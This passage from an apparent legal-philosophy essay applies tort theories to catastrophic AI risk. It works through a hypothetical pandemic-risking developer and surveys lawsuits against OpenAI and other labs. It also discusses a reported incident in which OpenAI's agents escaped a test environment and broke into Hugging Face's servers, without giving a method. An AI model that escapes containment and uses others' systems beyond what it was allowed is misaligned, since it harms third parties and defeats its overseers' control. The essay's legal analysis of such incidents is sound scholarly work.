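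Adar and Perry rely on the duty of care to connect a careless person to the people he wronged. This is difficult when a developer endangers everyone, because Cardozo's duty to people in foreseeable danger then covers the same people as Andrews's duty to the world at large, and no longer distinguishes the developer's victims from anyone else. Adar and Perry can answer that the duty never had to single anyone out, and that a driver who speeds through a crowd may wrong everyone in it.

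They also limit their moral claim to substantial risks. A 1 in 100,000 chance of death may not be substantial for any one person, even though the developer should have expected 80,000 deaths on average. Their claim would help people in this case only if they judged the risk by its total expected harm, as courts already do when deciding whether a precaution was worth taking.

While the system is running, one person could obtain a court order requiring the developer to carry out the tests, which would protect everybody. Once the danger has passed, the remaining remedies are less attractive. Nominal damages of one dollar per person would cost the developer $8 billion, which is too much to be nominal. Taking away the $2 billion it saved would give each person 25 cents. A court might do better to make one modest punitive award if the conduct was outrageous, or no award.

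### Why a promise to pay later fails

On McCarthy's theory, the developer infringed everyone's right against risk. Under his natural lottery, the developer would pay only the people it harms. This compensates everyone else only if they had a sound guarantee of payment if they were harmed.

Suppose the developer is worth $1 trillion and could hand over all of it after the pandemic. Claims for the 80 million people killed would total $800 trillion, so each family would receive $12,500 of the $10 million it was due. Before the pandemic, the guarantee would be worth 12.5 cents to each person, compared with a risk valued at $100. Even that figure assumes that the company keeps its value and the courts keep working through the pandemic.

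Insurance could not make up the difference. *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone* (Athrappully, 2026) reports that Anthropic warned in a filing of 10 November 2026 that the entire insurance industry might be unable to underwrite a catastrophe caused by AI. Money paid to a family also does not compensate the person who died. Under the risk-proportionality and hybrid rules, too, nobody receives anything until somebody suffers harm.

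That leaves direct payment, which McCarthy favoured for fatal diseases. The developer would owe each person $100, or $800 billion in total, before running the system. Handfield and Pisciotta suggest that a society could set one rule for a whole kind of activity and another for others, so judges would not have to devise this rule during a lawsuit.

The developer would also still owe each person about $99.88 after the danger had passed, because the guarantee was worth only 12.5 cents. Under negligence law, none of the eight billion people could recover this money.

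The developer might reply that it has already compensated everyone by inventing something useful. McCarthy accepts non-cash benefits as compensation if they make a person's prospects as good as they would have been without the risk, and a system that led to better medicines might be worth more than $100 to most people. But if the developer had run the tests, people would have received the same medicines a little later without the risk. The developer can therefore count only the value of having them sooner, and only for people who benefit.

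If the pandemic would have killed everyone, each person's risk would be worth $10,000, as it was for the plant's neighbours, and the total would be $80 trillion. No developer could pay that in advance, and nobody would be left to pay or collect it afterwards. McCarthy could then treat the risk as an unjustifiable infringement, like exposing someone to intense radiation. Under Yunmeng Cai's stricter version, which allows a risk only if compensation is guaranteed, the developer could not run the system.

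### What Hugging Face could claim

If OpenAI was careless and Hugging Face spent $500,000 (an invented figure) responding to the break-in, Hugging Face has a claim under every one of these theories. In 2024, van der Merwe and colleagues described a similar case, in which a program escapes from a developer's test environment and damages computers elsewhere. They thought the developer might be liable for failing to take reasonable precautions. Jacobs reports that some security researchers blamed the Hugging Face incident on a badly configured test environment, which would be a familiar kind of fault.

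Coleman and Stephen Perry would focus on the $500,000 loss. Ripstein would ask whether OpenAI used Hugging Face's property or damaged it. For him, if the agents' actions count as OpenAI's own use of the servers, they were a wrong even if they caused no loss. But nobody at OpenAI decided to use those servers, so the agents may be more like a dog that gets out of a badly fenced yard, in which case Hugging Face would have to show damage. This distinction would decide the claim if the agents had entered and left without causing any loss.

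According to Athrappully, a California law cited in a later lawsuit bars developers from arguing in their defence that an AI system caused the harm autonomously. OpenAI therefore cannot use that defence for its agents' actions, but proof that it was careless would still not show that it intended to break in.

McCarthy's natural lottery works well here, because OpenAI can pay $500,000 and Hugging Face still exists to receive it.

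Hugging Face chose not to sue. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, instead asked OpenAI to publish full records of what its models had done and to provide $100 million of computing power for cybersecurity work. He had said the company lacked the time and resources for a legal fight, according to Playtech's *OpenAI este dată în judecată după atacul asupra Hugging Face*. On Coleman's later view, OpenAI still has a duty to repair the loss if it was at fault. On Zipursky's view, OpenAI has no legal duty to pay unless Hugging Face sues, and only Hugging Face can exercise its power to sue.

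### Recovering for danger to everyone else

Even if OpenAI committed a completed tort against Hugging Face, it did not necessarily commit one against the public. Athrappully reports that OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot", and it may be evidence of a wider danger, but evidence that people are in danger is not an injury to them.

Suppose a jury found that OpenAI's test had also carried the 1 in 1,000 chance of a pandemic. The table shows who could claim for what, and whether Hugging Face could recover for the danger to everyone else.

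| Theory | Claim by an endangered person after the danger has passed | Claim by Hugging Face | Recovery for danger to everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coleman's later view | None, because she has lost nothing | Its loss | None |
| Weinrib | None, because she has suffered no injury | Compensation for the infringement of its right | None, and no punitive damages |
| Ripstein | None, because she still has everything that was hers | Compensation for the use of its property or the damage to it | None |
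| Stephen Perry | None for harm, though the risk may have wronged her | Its loss | None |
| Civil recourse | None, unless a legislature creates a new wrong | Compensation, if it chooses to sue | None, though punitive damages are possible for a deliberate wrong to Hugging Face |
| McCarthy | About $100 | Its loss | None, because each person has her own claim |
| Adar and Perry | A token sum, or a share of what the developer saved | Its loss, and an order if the danger continues | An order that protects everyone, or a modest punitive award |

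None of these theories implies that OpenAI owes Hugging Face the $800 billion. Most of them base an award on the claimant's own right or loss, and Hugging Face has no better claim than anyone else to money for the danger to a stranger in Peru. Weil's punitive damages would let Hugging Face collect, but he justifies them as a way to deter developers.

A court order is different because its benefits are hard to limit to the claimant. If a court requires safer testing to protect Hugging Face from another break-in, it also protects many other people. The computing power Delangue requested would also have helped people outside his company, but a court enforcing Hugging Face's rights would have little reason to order it.

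### Lawsuits over the risk

People have nonetheless asked courts to stop AI developers because of what their systems might do. In June 2023, anonymous plaintiffs brought a proposed class action against OpenAI and Microsoft, mainly over the personal data used to train ChatGPT. Courthouse News' *OpenAI sued over data collection practices* reports that they also accused OpenAI of disregarding a "catastrophic risk to humanity". They asked the court to freeze commercial access to OpenAI's products, and further development of them, until the company accepted an independent council and other safeguards. The 16 plaintiffs dropped the case that September but kept the right to refile, according to Bloomberg Law's *First OpenAI Web-Scraping Class Action Voluntarily Dismissed* (2023).

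The plaintiffs in *Cousart v. OpenAI*, another class action over training data, also complained about the dangers of AI. Judge Vince Chhabria dismissed the case in May 2024 but gave them 21 days to amend their complaint. He told them they were "in a court of law, not a town hall meeting", as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Microsoft Beat Proposed Class Action Over Web Scraping* (2024). A Florida woman had filed a similar suit that February. According to Daily Dot's *OpenAI sued for facilitating the eventual creation of autonomous, evil, murder bots*, she sought a pause in AI development and compensation for stolen data.

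These plaintiffs argued both that AI development endangers everyone and that OpenAI had already wronged them by taking their data. If OpenAI did take their data unlawfully, it may owe them money or have to delete the data. But that wrong gives a court no reason to stop AI development because of a possible catastrophe, just as the break-in gives Hugging Face no claim to $800 billion.

In May 2025, Tamlyn Hunt, a lawyer in Hawaii, asked a federal court to bar OpenAI from offering its products in the state until it showed that it had adopted comprehensive safety measures. He based his case on the danger the products posed rather than on harm they had already caused. His claims included negligent design and public nuisance, an unreasonable interference with the health, safety or comfort of the community. OpenAI replied that nuisance law does not cover "potential and abstract harm" from a lawful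 product, according to MLex's *OpenAI seeks to dismiss Hawaii lawsuit over safety commitments* (2025).

In *Hunt v. OpenAI, Inc* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii dismissed the case because Hunt lacked standing. The harms he feared to jobs, tourism and Hawaiian culture were too speculative, and he had not shown that they would affect him differently from other residents. An order against OpenAI would also leave its competitors free to offer similar systems in Hawaii. The court let him amend most of his claims, and OpenAI was again opposing his request for an injunction that October, as Mealey's *OpenAI Says Hawaii Man's Complaints About AI Not Grounds For Injunction* (2025) reports.

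In 2026, plaintiffs went to state courts and relied more on laws that protect the public. Lotz (2026), in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*, reported the first suit over the break-in on 29 September. The plaintiff, the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), says OpenAI's agents did not attack it. It is suing under California's unfair competition law for an order to keep the agents out of other people's computers. It claims it was harmed because it had to divert resources to informing regulators and the public about the incident. OpenAI says the suit has no merit.

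LASST's expense is like a neighbour's payment for a medical scan, since both respond to a danger rather than to the harm it threatened. But the neighbour pays to protect her own body, which the plant endangered, while LASST spent its money on a danger to others. This makes LASST more like the shopkeepers on the island with the wrecked bridge. Zipursky would probably say that OpenAI had not wronged LASST, although a legislature can let such a group sue for the public's benefit.

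State governments do not have to present themselves as victims in this way. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, partly to end what the Florida Attorney General called a "dangerous public nuisance". In September the state asked the court to stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent safeguards and approval. It argued that the company's leaders had asked the government to "tie them to the mast" (WLRN, *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI*, 2026). The state's request was still pending in mid-November, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*.

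Eight more states sued OpenAI in October. They allege that ChatGPT has already harmed their residents, but they also want to bar the company from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure they share human values (Report, *8 US states sue OpenAI, claiming ChatGPT harms young users*, 2026).

On 12 November, four nonprofit groups asked a San Francisco court to stop five companies from developing or deploying systems more capable than their current best. They sued under the same unfair competition law as LASST. Their lawyer, Matthew Platkin, says that knowingly developing systems with catastrophic risks is a public nuisance, according to Common Dreams' *Landmark Lawsuit Aims to Stop Big Tech’s Advanced, Unregulated, and ‘Insane’ AI*. By naming five companies, the groups partly avoid Hunt's problem with competitors. But they still have to persuade the court that a danger can be a nuisance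 before the worst of it happens, so their claim on behalf of the public raises the same question as a negligence claim.

### Whether danger to everyone belongs to public law

Van der Merwe and colleagues would choose regulation over tort law if they had to pick one to deal with a danger to everyone. Besides the judgment-proof problem, they point out that judges sometimes limit liability they consider enormous or indeterminate. The three authors would still keep tort law as a supplement, partly because companies may find it harder to influence many courts than one agency.

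Weil gives tort law a larger role, but he concedes that it cannot address some dangers. Suppose an American company publishes a model that helps Chinese developers catch up, and the added competition leads a second American company to release a system carelessly. Someone injured by that system could not plausibly sue the first company. Lawsuits in one country also cannot coordinate what developers do in others.

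A more philosophical version of the reply is that nobody has a complaint of her own if the developer endangered everyone equally. The court in Hawaii came close to this view when it asked how the harms would affect Hunt in particular. But if a drunk pilot wrongs his only passenger even though he lands safely, he would also wrong each of two hundred passengers on a fuller plane. Otherwise a careless person could escape private claims by endangering more people.

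A better reason for preferring public law is that how much risk to accept in return for a new technology affects everyone, which makes it hard to settle between two parties. One claimant might insist on closing a company that most people want to keep open, while another might drop her case for money and leave everyone else in danger. An OpenAI spokesman has said that AI policies should apply to the whole industry rather than to one company. He has an interest in saying so, but a court that stops one developer may only help its rivals. This is a good argument for letting public bodies set the standard, but it doesn't settle whether a developer that falls below the standard wrongs each person it endangers.

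The argument also depends on a public body acting. The Trump administration had declined to pursue large-scale regulation of AI, and Hindustan Times describes the lawsuits by states and private groups as attempts to force changes in the meantime. Zipursky's principle of civil recourse covers only people who have already been wronged. But the state also forbids people to shut down a dangerous system themselves, so it has a similar reason to give them some lawful protection while the danger lasts. That is a much better reason for ordering the safety tests, or for allowing a suit by an attorney general, than for paying everyone $100.
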